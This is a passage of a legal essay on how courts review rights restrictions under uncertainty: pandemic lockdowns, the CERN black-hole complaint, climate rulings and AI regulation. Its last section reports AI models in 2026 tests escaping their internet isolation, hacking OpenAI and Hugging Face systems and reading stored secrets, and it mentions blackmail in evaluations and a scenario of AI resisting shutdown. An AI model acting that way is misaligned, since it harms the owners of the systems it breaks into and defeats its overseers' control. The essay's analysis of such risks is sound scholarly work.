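| Necessity | no milder measure would work as well | a milder measure would work at least as well |
| Balancing | the benefits justify the harm to rights | the harm to rights outweighs the benefits |

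A ban on outdoor protests would have passed the suitability stage in March 2020 because nobody could rule out that it slowed the virus, but a ban on online protests would have failed. At the necessity stage, a ban on barbecues would survive until researchers found, for example, that the virus rarely travelled more than two metres. Judges would then have good evidence that a milder rule, such as letting people barbecue three metres apart, would work.

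In terms of Alexy's formula, an emergency mainly makes the claim that a lockdown will save lives less reliable. It does not make the lockdown less intrusive or change the abstract importance of liberty and life. The precautionary version of the test changes the balancing stage only by preventing this doubt from counting against the government.

Ondřejek and Horák limit their proposal in two ways. The test tightens as evidence accumulates, so a measure that passed in the first month could fail in the sixth. It also covers only measures meant to avert or reduce the crisis, and the government must prove that a measure qualifies. A ministry could not, for instance, use the relaxed test to defend an unrelated ban on strikes. They also reject the much weaker reasonableness tests found in American and British law, because these have no final balancing stage. They think China's "zero-Covid" lockdowns,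 which continued until late 2022, would probably pass a reasonableness test.

The precautionary version still strongly favours governments. A judge who thought it 60 per cent likely that a curfew was useless would have to uphold it, because 60 per cent is not "very likely". Ondřejek and Horák also do not say which side would have to produce evidence at each stage, which could decide many cases.

A deeper problem is how they connect uncertainty with severity. Knowing less about a disaster widens the range of possible outcomes, including harmless ones, and gives no reason to expect the worst. Yet they argue that the less we know, the more severe the consequences we should expect if the government does nothing. If courts accepted this argument, a government that knew less about a danger would have a stronger case for restricting rights.

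### Weak and strong precaution

The *precautionary principle* began in environmental policy in the 1970s. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. During the pandemic, Canadian governments and judges often relied on the principle as if it had one agreed meaning. Labelle Eastaugh shows that it has several, using four versions identified by the legal scholar Richard Stewart.

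Suppose that scientists suspect a new pesticide of causing cancer but cannot estimate the risk. The four versions would work as follows:

- The government may regulate the pesticide despite the uncertainty.
- If it chooses to regulate, it must keep use below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm.
- It must require the best available technology, unless the manufacturer shows that there is no meaningful risk.
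- It must ban the pesticide, unless the manufacturer shows that there is no meaningful risk.

The first two versions are *weak* because they leave the government free to do nothing, while the last two are *strong* because uncertainty itself creates a duty to act.

Canadian judges have moved between weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle without noticing. In a 2015 case about speed limiters on heavy vehicles, the Ontario Court of Appeal used a weak version, under which uncertainty does not bar precautions. In a 2010 case about the exclusion of gay men from giving blood, a lower Ontario court used a strong version, describing the principle as "the justification for acting in the face of uncertainty". Many pandemic judgments used similarly strong wording.

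Labelle Eastaugh argues that courts should give the strong versions no independent role in justifying limits on rights, because those versions assume much of what the government must prove. If the state has a duty to act on an uncertain danger, fulfilling it looks like a legitimate aim, and anything that reduces the danger is suitable. If the duty is to make the danger as small as possible, no milder measure can be good enough. The government then passes most of the test with very little evidence. The fourth version also requires people to prove that their conduct is safe, whereas the Charter requires the state to justify restricting them.

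As Labelle Eastaugh reads the trial judgment in *Taylor*, the judge took the precautionary principle to require maximum suppression of the virus, so Taylor's package of milder measures was inadequate almost by definition. The province may have had good reasons to aim for maximum suppression, but how much risk a society should accept is a political choice, and this interpretation of the principle made it look like a medical requirement.

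The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong precaution can also contradict itself. A government with a duty to prevent every uncertain harm would have to close schools because that may slow an epidemic, but also keep them open because closing them may do serious and poorly understood harm to children.

Defenders of strong precaution can reply that when a harm is irreversible, waiting for proof may mean losing the chance to prevent it. That is a good reason to let governments act early, but the weak version already allows that. The strong version adds only a duty to act, which a court does not need to consider when deciding whether a government was allowed to restrict a right.

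The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar conclusion in *Taylor*. Several parties asked it to make the precautionary principle part of the *Oakes* test. The majority declined because it considered the test already flexible enough to account for serious threats and inconclusive science. The decision keeps strong versions of the principle from serving as a separate justification in Canadian constitutional law, but it leaves open how much latitude lower courts should give.

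### Matching deference to the danger

Friedman and Sangiuliano propose that courts defer more to the government when the feared harm is graver and more likely. The government would need strong evidence to justify a restriction if both gravity and likelihood are low, limited evidence if both are high, and something in between if only one is high.

Under this proposal, the scale would apply at every stage of the *Oakes* test. Gravity and likelihood would first help determine how important the government's aim is. They would then determine how much evidence the government needs to show that the measure works and that milder ones would not work as well. In the final balance, they would help judges estimate what the measure achieves.

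Canadian judges already weigh the likelihood of harm against its severity in other fields. In *R v Mabior* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide when people with a sexually transmitted infection commit a crime by not telling a partner. Studies put the chance of passing on HIV through unprotected vaginal sex at between 0.05 and 0.26 per cent, and the Court considered this significant. It also endorsed a ruling that a 1 to 2.5 per cent chance of passing on hepatitis C was not significant, because that disease is less serious. Similarly, bail courts may release a shoplifter who will almost certainly steal again and detain someone who is much less likely to reoffend but might kill.

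This proposal has an advantage over the precautionary version of the test because it leaves the burden on the government and distinguishes a grave, likely danger from one that is merely uncertain. It also rejects assuming the worst case, which would decide the result before the judges considered any evidence.

But someone has to estimate the likelihood. The judges in *Mabior* had studies of actual transmission, whereas there may be no data on an unprecedented danger. Friedman and Sangiuliano suggest that judges may tolerate doubt about whether a harm will happen if it is obviously severe. They require some evidence of likelihood, which prevents a government from relying on severity alone, but they do not specify how much. Their scale could therefore become a pure sliding scale in the cases where that is most dangerous.

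### Keeping restrictions provisional

No formula settles these cases, so it matters a great deal whether a restriction can be changed as knowledge improves. A sunset date limits how long a mistaken restriction can last, unless the legislature renews it out of habit, as has happened with terrorism laws. The German emergency brake had an end date, and its local triggers also lifted restrictions where infections fell.

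A short restriction can still be serious. An order that keeps a chaplain from a dying patient for one evening may deprive that patient of the last rites altogether. Judges should therefore ask how long a restriction lasts and why the government chose that period.

Without a duty to gather evidence and revise restrictions, officials who never measured the effects of a curfew could indefinitely claim the latitude that courts give to decisions made under uncertainty. In the cannabis case, the German court required the legislature to keep monitoring the prohibition's effects, including by studying what happened in other countries.

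Courts can also examine how officials used the evidence they had. They could require a government to specify the harm it fears, assess the effects of both acting and not acting, consult experts, and explain any departure from their advice. Judges without training in epidemiology can still check whether the experts followed their own rules, considered the available research, and gave consistent reasons. These checks can expose a restriction that officials chose for other reasons and justified afterwards, though they cannot show that a restriction works.

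Review should become stricter as time passes, because excuses that were good in the first weeks weaken. Labelle Eastaugh gives the example of New Brunswick, which reimposed a lockdown in January 2022. By then, vaccines and prior infection had made the disease much less deadly, and the government's stated aim had changed from protecting people from infection to relieving hospitals. It wanted to cut contacts by 30 per cent so that hospitals would have about 150 patients instead of a projected 220. That may have been a good reason, but the province never explained how the danger compared with that of a severe influenza season, for which governments do not order lockdowns.

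To decide whether officials acted lawfully in the past, judges should consider what the officials could have known at the time, as the Supreme Court of Canada did with a travel ban that the province had already lifted. If a restriction is still in force, judges should use current knowledge to decide whether it may continue. Otherwise, a restriction based on a reasonable mistake could remain in force even after the mistake is discovered.

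Comparing how a government treats similar activities is especially useful when the science is poor. The Strasbourg chamber did not need to know how contagious the virus was to ask why people could work together in factories but not gather outdoors. The government may have a reason, for example that the country cannot do without its factories, but it has to give that reason. This requirement protects unpopular activities, such as protests, from bearing more than their share of the restrictions. However, a government can also remove the inconsistency by closing the factories, so equal treatment does not guarantee that anyone will be freer.

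### When no data arrive

Most of these devices depend on evidence arriving later. During the pandemic, it arrived within weeks. Officials counted infections and deaths every day and could compare regions that had imposed different restrictions. If a government lifted a measure too early, cases rose and it could reimpose the measure. Even the first decisions had some basis in earlier epidemics, and doctors could compare the new disease with influenza.

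Before an unprecedented catastrophe happens, there may be no evidence of whether a restriction is working. Suppose that a dangerous technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and that a restriction would halve that chance. The probability of ten years with no disaster is about 90 per cent without the restriction and about 95 per cent with it. A court could therefore learn almost nothing from ten years without a disaster about whether the restriction worked.

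Years without a disaster also provide little evidence about whether the danger is real. A judge who began by thinking the 1 per cent annual danger equally likely to be real or imaginary would, after ten unrestricted years without a disaster, still put the chance that it was real at about 47 per cent. The government and its critics could still reasonably disagree about whether a disaster was coming.

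If the uncertainty persists, a sunset date is less useful because the legislature may have nothing new to consider when it arrives. It also becomes harder to decide when courts should apply stricter review. Judges who become stricter simply because time has passed may remove a restriction while the danger is as great as ever. But if they become stricter only as uncertainty falls, as Ondřejek and Horák propose, the relaxed test may never end. Ondřejek and Horák designed that test for a crisis in which ignorance is temporary, and it would be much harder to justify as a permanent rule.

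Scientific uncertainty has less effect on checks of consistency and of the decision-making process, since neither depends on a disaster having occurred. A court can still ask why a government restricts one laboratory and not another doing the same work, or whether ministers ignored their own scientific advisers. The duty to gather evidence becomes more important, but because officials cannot meet it by waiting for a disaster, they would have to look for indirect evidence, such as near-accidents, controlled experiments and failures in smaller systems. They would also have to say in advance which findings would lead them to loosen or tighten the restriction.

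## The duty to protect people from a possible catastrophe

A government can also violate human rights by doing too little. If officials know that a chemical plant may explode and do nothing, the people living beside it can complain that the state failed to protect their lives. The *duty to protect* obliges a state to guard people's lives and rights against dangers, including those that private companies create. People who want a government to act against a feared catastrophe rely on this duty, as do governments defending a restriction on rights.

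### What triggers the duty

A London teacher became obsessed with a pupil, and in 1988 he shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored months of warnings. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state violates the right to life if the authorities knew or should have known of "a real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. The family lost on this point because the Court did not think the police should have recognised such a risk. The Court added that the duty must not place an impossible burden on the authorities, and that the police must respect other people's rights in carrying it out.

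The *Osman* test works for a threat to one person but is a poor fit for hazards to a whole district. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), an article on whether international law obliges states to regulate AI, discusses a separate line of Strasbourg cases on dangerous activities and natural disasters. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip buried nearby homes about two years after experts had warned of the danger. *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned mudslides in a mountain town. In such cases the state must have laws and supervision in place before anyone can say who will die. For a dangerous activity, this means rules on licensing, operation, security and inspection.

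The Human Rights Committee takes a similarly broad view in its General Comment 36 on the right to life. States must respond with due diligence to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and they can violate the right even if nobody dies. The Committee's examples include industrial accidents, pollution and life-threatening diseases.

Under these rules a danger must be foreseeable, but it need not be imminent. Foreseeability was easy to show in the Strasbourg cases, because it is common knowledge that rotting rubbish gives off methane and that mud slides down mountains. A German case dealt with an alleged danger that most experts said did not exist.

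### A complaint about the end of the world

In 2008 a German woman living in Zurich asked the courts to protect her from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that smashes protons together in a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva. It belongs to CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research. According to one theory of gravity, the collisions could create microscopic black holes. The woman feared that one would grow and swallow the Earth, in the worst case in less than five years.

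Because CERN is immune from the jurisdiction of its member states' courts, the complainant asked the judges to order Germany, then one of twenty members, to press CERN to limit collision energy to a level that older accelerators had already reached safely. Germany might have failed even if it had tried, since each member has one vote on CERN's council.

Most physicists saw no danger. They doubted that the collider would produce black holes, and expected any that formed to evaporate at once. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere, and that certain dense stars would not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them. Two administrative courts accepted the German government's assessment that the experiments were safe.

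The woman then went to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, BVerfG). In BVerfG (2010), an order of 18 February 2010 (2 BvR 2502/08), a three-judge chamber declined to take up her complaint. It considered the governing principles already settled by two earlier rulings on nuclear power, so the order is mainly interesting for how it applied those principles to a danger that might not exist.

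### How unlikely the catastrophe must be

The chamber began with the constitutional right to life and physical integrity, which requires the state to protect people as well as not harm them. Judges will find a breach only if the state has taken no precautions, or if its precautions are entirely unsuitable or fall far short of the goal. This is a lenient standard, but the chamber added that officials bear a heightened responsibility when they cannot be sure what their decisions will cause. In such cases they must gather as much information as possible and assess the risk as rationally as they can.

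The greater the potential harm, the lower the probability needed to trigger the duty. If many people could die or suffer serious injury, early signs of a developing danger are enough in principle to trigger it. If a scientific project could cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" proportions, that outcome must be *practically excluded* on the basis of current science and technology.

The complainant had to show more than that nobody had ruled out the disaster with certainty. The judges distinguished reasonable doubts from *residual risk*, the danger that nobody can rule out with certainty but that the law requires people to bear. A doubt is reasonable if there is an intelligible way for the catastrophe to happen, and if scientists are discussing it or at least cannot fully rule it out. The state must then take suitable precautions, or stop taking part in the dangerous activity if it is involved.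 It does not have to act on a purely hypothetical chain of events.

The idea of residual risk comes from an August 1978 decision by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about a fast breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. A lower court had doubted whether the licensing statute was constitutional, but the Constitutional Court upheld it. It reasoned that a legislature that insisted on absolute safety would have to ban almost every use of technology, because human knowledge is never complete. Authorities could license a reactor if, by the standards of practical reason, serious damage was practically excluded. It held that everyone had to bear the remaining uncertainty as a burden of living in a technological society.

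The 2010 chamber extended this reasoning to pure research. It held that the state may support experiments that carry a residual risk. It reasoned that physicists working at the limits of knowledge can never completely rule out surprising effects, so freedom of research would mean little for them if they had to. Officials must still use the available sources of knowledge and obtain an expert analysis of the risk.

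Neither decision gives a probability below which a disaster counts as "practically excluded". This avoids false precision, but it leaves unclear where residual risk begins. Two judges could agree that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance and still disagree about whether the state must prevent it. The chamber's test depends more on whether there are good reasons to take a danger seriously than on its estimated probability.

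### Why the complainant lost

According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found the woman "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". The chamber explained in some detail what such an account requires:

- It must deal with the evidence and arguments against it.
- In an advanced science, it must argue at an adequate technical level.
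- It may not rely on assumptions that contradict well-tested knowledge in the field.
- Other people must be able to test the causal story independently.

Her complaint did not meet these requirements. Some of her supporting ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", had not appeared in any scientific publication, and she acknowledged that nobody had worked them out even in outline. She also argued that the state had to refute her warning by experiment, but the judges held that nobody can substantiate a warning by demanding that others disprove it.

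The size of the feared harm did not excuse her from giving a coherent account. It affects how readily the state must act, but only once someone has substantiated the warning. Otherwise, the judges thought, opponents could stop any research project by inventing a catastrophe, and officials could not tell relevant warnings from "hypothetical prophecies". In Kalkar, by contrast, nobody disputed that a reactor contains deadly radioactive material, so the only question was whether engineers could control it.

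The chamber also declined to resolve the scientific dispute. In its view, the government has to weigh conflicting scientific opinions, and courts only check whether it did so responsibly. The government must consider every tenable view but does not have to adopt each one. A purely theoretical objection does not give a court objective grounds for doubt merely because most scientists cannot disprove it. The judges feared that experiments in nuclear physics would become impossible if such objections were enough.

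Under the order, it is hard to decide when a minority opinion creates a reasonable doubt. Some scientists shared the complainant's fear, so experts were arguably discussing it. The BVerfG answered that even these scientists claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions, while the majority rejected the assumptions themselves. This was a good reason to dismiss her complaint, but it would be much weaker if a large minority of specialists had experimental evidence for several steps on the way to disaster. The order does not settle how large or how well supported such a minority must be.

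The order also leaves open whether Germany has a duty to protect people from an international organisation it belongs to. Governments increasingly share large projects, so a later court may have to decide the question.

### Johnson's questions about the risk assessment

The chamber let the government rely on the majority view among scientists. But most experts on particle collisions want colliders to run, and many work on one. A judge who cannot follow the physics has to decide how much to trust their assurances that colliders are safe.

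*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) proposes that judges examine the quality of the risk assessment instead of trying to repeat it. A federal court in Hawaii had already dismissed a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider for lack of jurisdiction, so no American judge had considered whether the collider was safe.

Johnson first shows why a cost-benefit calculation would not help. Judge Richard Posner had made one for an older American accelerator, assuming benefits of $2.1 billion, costs of $1.7 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance over ten years of human extinction, which he values at a discounted loss of $500 trillion. The expected loss from extinction is therefore $500 million, which leaves the project with a net loss of $100 million. Posner admitted that he had plucked the yearly benefit "out of the air". Johnson raised the total benefit to $3 billion and lowered the value of a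 human life from $50,000 to $35,000. With his rounding and discounting, the loss from extinction became about $180 trillion, and the same project showed a net gain of about $1.1 billion. If the loss is infinite, the project fails the test unless the probability of extinction is exactly zero.

Under Johnson's alternative, judges would look for unstable theory, technical mistakes, wishful thinking within the group and conflicts of interest. *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, his 2021 restatement, includes fraud as a fifth item. These are questions about people and institutions, and courts answer similar ones whenever they decide whether to believe a witness.

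The theory behind the collider's safety had changed quickly:

| Year | Argument that black holes were no danger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No accelerator in the foreseeable future could make one | In 2001 theorists showed that the new collider could, if space has extra dimensions |
| 2003 | Any black hole would evaporate | In 2004 a leading theorist questioned the evaporation theory, and CERN later stopped resting its case on it |
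| 2008 | Black holes would grow too slowly to matter, or else the survival of certain stars rules out the danger | This was CERN's argument when the collider started |

A judge has some reason to be cautious about a third confident assurance if the first two lost their basis within about five years, even though each new argument may well have been better than the last.

Scientists have misjudged dangers before. In 1954 American physicists predicted that a hydrogen bomb would explode with a force of five megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would stay almost inert. Fallout killed a member of a Japanese fishing crew outside the supposed danger zone. Before the older American accelerator started up, a safety review put the maximum risk that it would destroy the Earth at 1 in 5,000, under one set of assumptions, and described this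 as leaving a comfortable margin. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that such a risk was alarming, and the reviewers reduced the ceiling to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew their opinion on what was acceptable.

The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, whom Johnson cites, express the general point as a formula. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then:

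**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

An expert's estimate of the chance of disaster covers only the case where the expert's argument is right. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The total chance of disaster is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

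This is a good reason to distrust very small probability estimates, but the formula does not give a better estimate, because the chance of disaster if the argument fails is usually unknown. That chance may still be very small, since a mistake in a paper about black holes does not mean that a dangerous one will form.

Conflicts of interest are easier for a court to examine. One safety paper on the American accelerator had four authors, three of whom planned to experiment there. According to Johnson, everyone who wrote the two main papers on black holes at CERN was affiliated with CERN. He compares this to a drug company relying on its own employees to declare a drug safe. He would let lawyers question the scientists under oath and read their internal correspondence to see whether anyone had kept quiet about doubts.

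His preliminary impression was unfavourable to CERN, although he took no position on whether a court should stop the collider. He rejected a policy of always refusing to hear such cases, because scientists would then decide alone what risks everyone else must run. He also rejected a policy of stopping every experiment that judges could not understand, because anyone could then block research. The collider has since run at close to its full design energy without harm, which is reassuring about the physics but does not show that the safety review was independent.

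A difficulty with Johnson's approach is that almost every project at the frontier of science has new theory, few independent experts and a lot of money at stake. A court that treated these features as proof of danger would stop nearly all such projects. The features are better evidence that the risk assessment may be unreliable than that the project is dangerous, so the natural remedy is a new assessment by people with less to gain. Judges should scrutinize those who warn of the danger in the same way, because they can also have fragile theories, careers that depend on being right, and a habit of listening mainly to each other.

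Johnson's questions would fit fairly well into German law. The chamber required officials to use all available sources of knowledge, and a judge could ask whether they had consulted anyone independent, without having to decide who was right about black holes. But the chamber held inadmissible the complaint that the German government had adopted the majority's assessment without examining it.

### Climate change and better evidence

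Courts have demanded much more from governments on climate change, where the evidence is far stronger. Scientists can measure emissions and warming, and estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a given level. A court can therefore compare a government's plan with the government's own goal.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did this in March 2021. The country's 2019 climate law required a 55 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, but set no adequate path for cuts after that. The judges used an official advisory council's estimate that Germany could emit about 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards while doing its share to keep warming well below 2 degrees. The law would have allowed it to emit most of that by 2030.

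The court did not find that Germany had breached its duty to protect life and health, because the legislature had acted and its efforts were not plainly inadequate. The complainants won instead on an argument about liberty. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so if Germany used up its budget by 2030, later governments would have to restrict daily life drastically. The constitution obliges the legislature to spread these burdens on freedom over time, and the law left too much of them to the younger generation. Parliament soon raised the target for 2030 to 65 per cent and added further targets up to climate neutrality in 2045.

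This reverses the usual relationship between safety and freedom, because a government violated people's liberty by restricting emissions too little. The argument could apply to other dangers that become harder to control with time. But the judges had two facts that are rarely available about an unprecedented catastrophe. They knew that severe restrictions would eventually be necessary, because the constitution required climate neutrality, and they could estimate how much each year of delay would add to those restrictions. If a danger might be imaginary, delay might also spare people unnecessary restrictions.

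The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women argued that heatwaves threatened their health and that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The Court found, by 16 votes to 1, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, which it interpreted as including protection from the serious effects of climate change. Switzerland had missed its own target for 2020 and had not set a national carbon budget or an equivalent limit.

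The Court gave states little discretion over whether to pursue climate goals and much more over how to reach them. The association had to show only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that Swiss action would have prevented a particular heatwave. Judge Eicke, the dissenter, thought the majority had gone beyond what the Convention allows. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament also objected, and declared in June 2024 that the country was already doing enough.

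Climate science still has large uncertainties, such as how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. These affect estimates of the size and timing of the harm, but no serious body of experts disputes that the harm is real. Governments had also accepted the science and promised to act on it, so judges could hold them to their own standards. The woman in the CERN case could not point to measurements, an official finding of danger or a broken promise.

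### Whether states must regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that the duty to protect already obliges states to regulate the development of advanced AI, including by private companies, and to cooperate with each other. They accept that nobody can say how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they consider the risk greater than zero. They also argue that international law requires precaution, and that precaution forms part of the right to life.

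A risk above zero is not enough to trigger a duty to protect because, as the Kalkar judges recognised, every technology carries some risk that nobody can exclude. The article goes further by describing a way the disaster could happen, in which a very capable system pursues a badly specified goal, gathers resources for it and resists attempts to switch it off. That is a coherent account of a danger, which the collider complainant failed to give. Whether it is well enough supported to trigger a duty depends on the evidence for each step.

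Whether precaution is a general principle of international law is disputed, as the article's notes show. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea observed a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary international law. But a World Trade Organization panel had found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and in 2007 the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst limited the principle to the environment. The article argues in response that precaution has spread to chemicals, food safety and public health, and that its original purpose was to protect people. These points make it reasonable to extend the principle to AI, but they do not prove that states have already accepted that extension.

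Even where the principle applies, it may apply only in its weak form, which permits action without requiring it. The best support for an obligation to act comes from the same 2011 opinion, which requires states that sponsor deep seabed mining to take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". But those states had accepted specific duties under a treaty and had chosen to sponsor the mining.

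The link to the right to life is more promising, because nearly every state accepts that right and several bodies can hear complaints about it. In General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee endorses a precautionary approach, though only for environmental harm. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights did the same in a 2017 advisory opinion. Druzin and colleagues argue that the source of a threat should not matter, since states must also protect people from disease and natural disasters. They quote Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, who said that states cannot wait until the last minute and must address the causes of a violation.

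The Committee's decisions give this duty less support than its general comment does. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), islanders in the Torres Strait complained that rising seas would make their homes uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years. The article correctly cites the case as evidence that a threat need not be imminent, but the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to build defences and help people adapt. It did find violations of the islanders' rights to home and family life and to their culture. A right-to-life complaint about a disputed threat to everyone would be harder to win than this one, which concerned a well-documented threat to a specific group.

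The article's most ambitious suggestion is to reverse the burden of proof, so that states keep AI products off the market until their makers fully understand the potential harms, including any threat to human existence. The article concedes that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills. Taken literally, the standard would also keep almost every new technology off the market, which is the result the Kalkar judges wanted to avoid.

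Critics such as John McGinnis object to any regulation of AI at this stage. He argues that AI brings certain benefits while the existential danger is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, whom opponents of precaution often quote. Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments choose the least costly effective measures. McGinnis's argument is strongest against expensive restrictions and has little force against measures that would produce the knowledge he wants regulators to wait for.

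The article therefore makes a good case for a modest duty. The Strasbourg cases and General Comment 36 support requiring a state to investigate a serious and intelligible warning, supervise the activity and keep its assessment up to date. They give much less support for a duty to ban or delay AI development. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take.

### From a duty to act to a particular restriction

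If a court finds that a state must protect people from a dangerous technology, that duty gives a ban on the technology a legitimate aim. The state may impose the ban only if it also passes the other stages of the proportionality test.

A state can usually meet the duty in many ways. In September 1977 the Red Army Faction kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the German employers' federation, and threatened to kill him unless the government released eleven prisoners. His son asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order the exchange. The judges agreed that the state had to protect Schleyer's life, but they left the choice of means to the government because a fixed rule would let terrorists predict the state's response, and because the state also had to protect everyone else. His kidnappers murdered him days later. The judges accepted that the choice could in special cases narrow to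 a single measure, if nothing else would protect life effectively. A government that defends a ban as its duty would have to show that the ban was the only effective measure.

Some measures, such as the threat of pain in *Gäfgen*, stay unlawful even then.

Courts also review inaction less strictly than action. German judges will rule against the state for failing to protect people only if its efforts are plainly inadequate, but they will strike down a restriction if a milder one would have worked equally well. A legislature therefore has considerable room between doing too little and doing too much. Two countries could lawfully respond to the same danger in different ways, one with a licensing system and the other with a duty to report accidents.

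When a citizen sues for protection, the burden of proof also shifts to the citizen, who must substantiate the danger. A government that restricts a right must instead justify the restriction. A citizen demanding a ban could therefore lose on the same thin evidence as a government defending one in another case.

The duty to protect people and the power to restrict their rights may also require different probabilities of harm. Under the CERN order, the state must take precautions against an apocalyptic harm if experts cannot fully rule out an intelligible way for it to happen. But the same court required a specific danger before the police could screen people's data for terrorist sleepers. A government can therefore have a duty to act on a serious danger even when the evidence is too weak to justify its harshest powers.

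In that situation the government has to find measures that restrict people less. It can pay for independent safety research, inspect laboratories, require companies to report accidents, or stop funding the activity. The collider complainant essentially wanted Germany to stop funding the machine she feared. A private laboratory that uses its own money has a stronger claim to be left alone, so the government would need better evidence to close it than to withdraw from its own project.

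## Applying the tests to restrictions on advanced AI

A court reviewing a restriction on advanced AI in late 2026 would have better evidence of danger than the German judges had about the collider, but much weaker evidence than judges have about climate change. AI systems have broken into real computers without permission. None has caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether one will.

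### The evidence in late 2026

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the UN Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity". He asked the countries that host AI developers to agree on red lines, and called for independent verification (Katanich, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*). A government could cite the speech to show that others share its concern. But Türk said he shared the concerns of "industry insiders", so a judge assessing the size of the danger would have to hear from them directly.

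Events in July 2026 are better evidence. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company acknowledged that the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of the platform's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

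These break-ins are observed harms. The evidence for blackmail is weaker. As The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* notes, blackmail has appeared in published evaluations from more than one developer, but those evaluations use invented scenarios. Human extinction is an extrapolation. It would require future systems to be far more capable, to pursue goals that nobody intended, to stay out of their developers' control, and to defeat everyone who tried to stop them. The July incidents support part of Druzin and colleagues' causal account, because the models acted outside their assigned tasks and escaped their confinement, but they are little evidence that a system could then overcome a determined human response.

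Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong past record gave 0.38 per cent.

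Even the lowest of these figures is nearly four times a probability floor of 1 in 1,000. But they summarise opinions and cover decades, one doubled when the question was reworded, and all predate the systems of 2026. A judge could reasonably conclude that the probability is unknown and that many informed people do not consider it negligible.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will be transformative, but they expect its effects to arrive slowly, only as fast as people and organisations adopt it. They want AI policy to centre on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from accidents and attacks. Their argument matters at the necessity stage, because a government that could protect people by hardening hospitals and power grids would have a weaker case for restricting researchers.

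### Whether there is a public emergency

A government that wanted to derogate would have a respectable argument. In the Belmarsh litigation, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an attack was imminent if it could come at any time. AI models have now escaped a test environment and taken control of another company's server. A later model might do this more skilfully, and if it copied itself onto enough machines, it might be impossible to shut down. Governments would then have to act before they knew such a model existed. A threat of extinction is also a threat to the life of the nation.

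The argument that there is no emergency is stronger. The United Kingdom could point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, whereas the July models stole code and passwords. Any argument that such thefts will lead to mass death has to rely on the disputed steps, and the Siracusa Principles rule out emergency measures imposed merely because of an apprehension of potential danger.

A government must also show that ordinary restrictions are plainly inadequate, which is difficult if it has tried few of them. European Union law already prohibits some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but according to The Next Web, none of these red lines limits what a system may be capable of doing. States can introduce Türk's proposals, such as independent verification, through ordinary legislation.

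The evidence of late 2026 would therefore probably not justify a derogation. This is an inference, since no court has considered the question. A single event could change the answer. For example, if a system were spreading through hospital networks and its developer could not stop it, the emergency would be actual, regardless of what experts thought about the risk of extinction. Until something like that happens, restrictions on AI have to satisfy the ordinary limitation clauses.

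### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

The United States has already forced powerful models off the market without derogating from any human rights treaty. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

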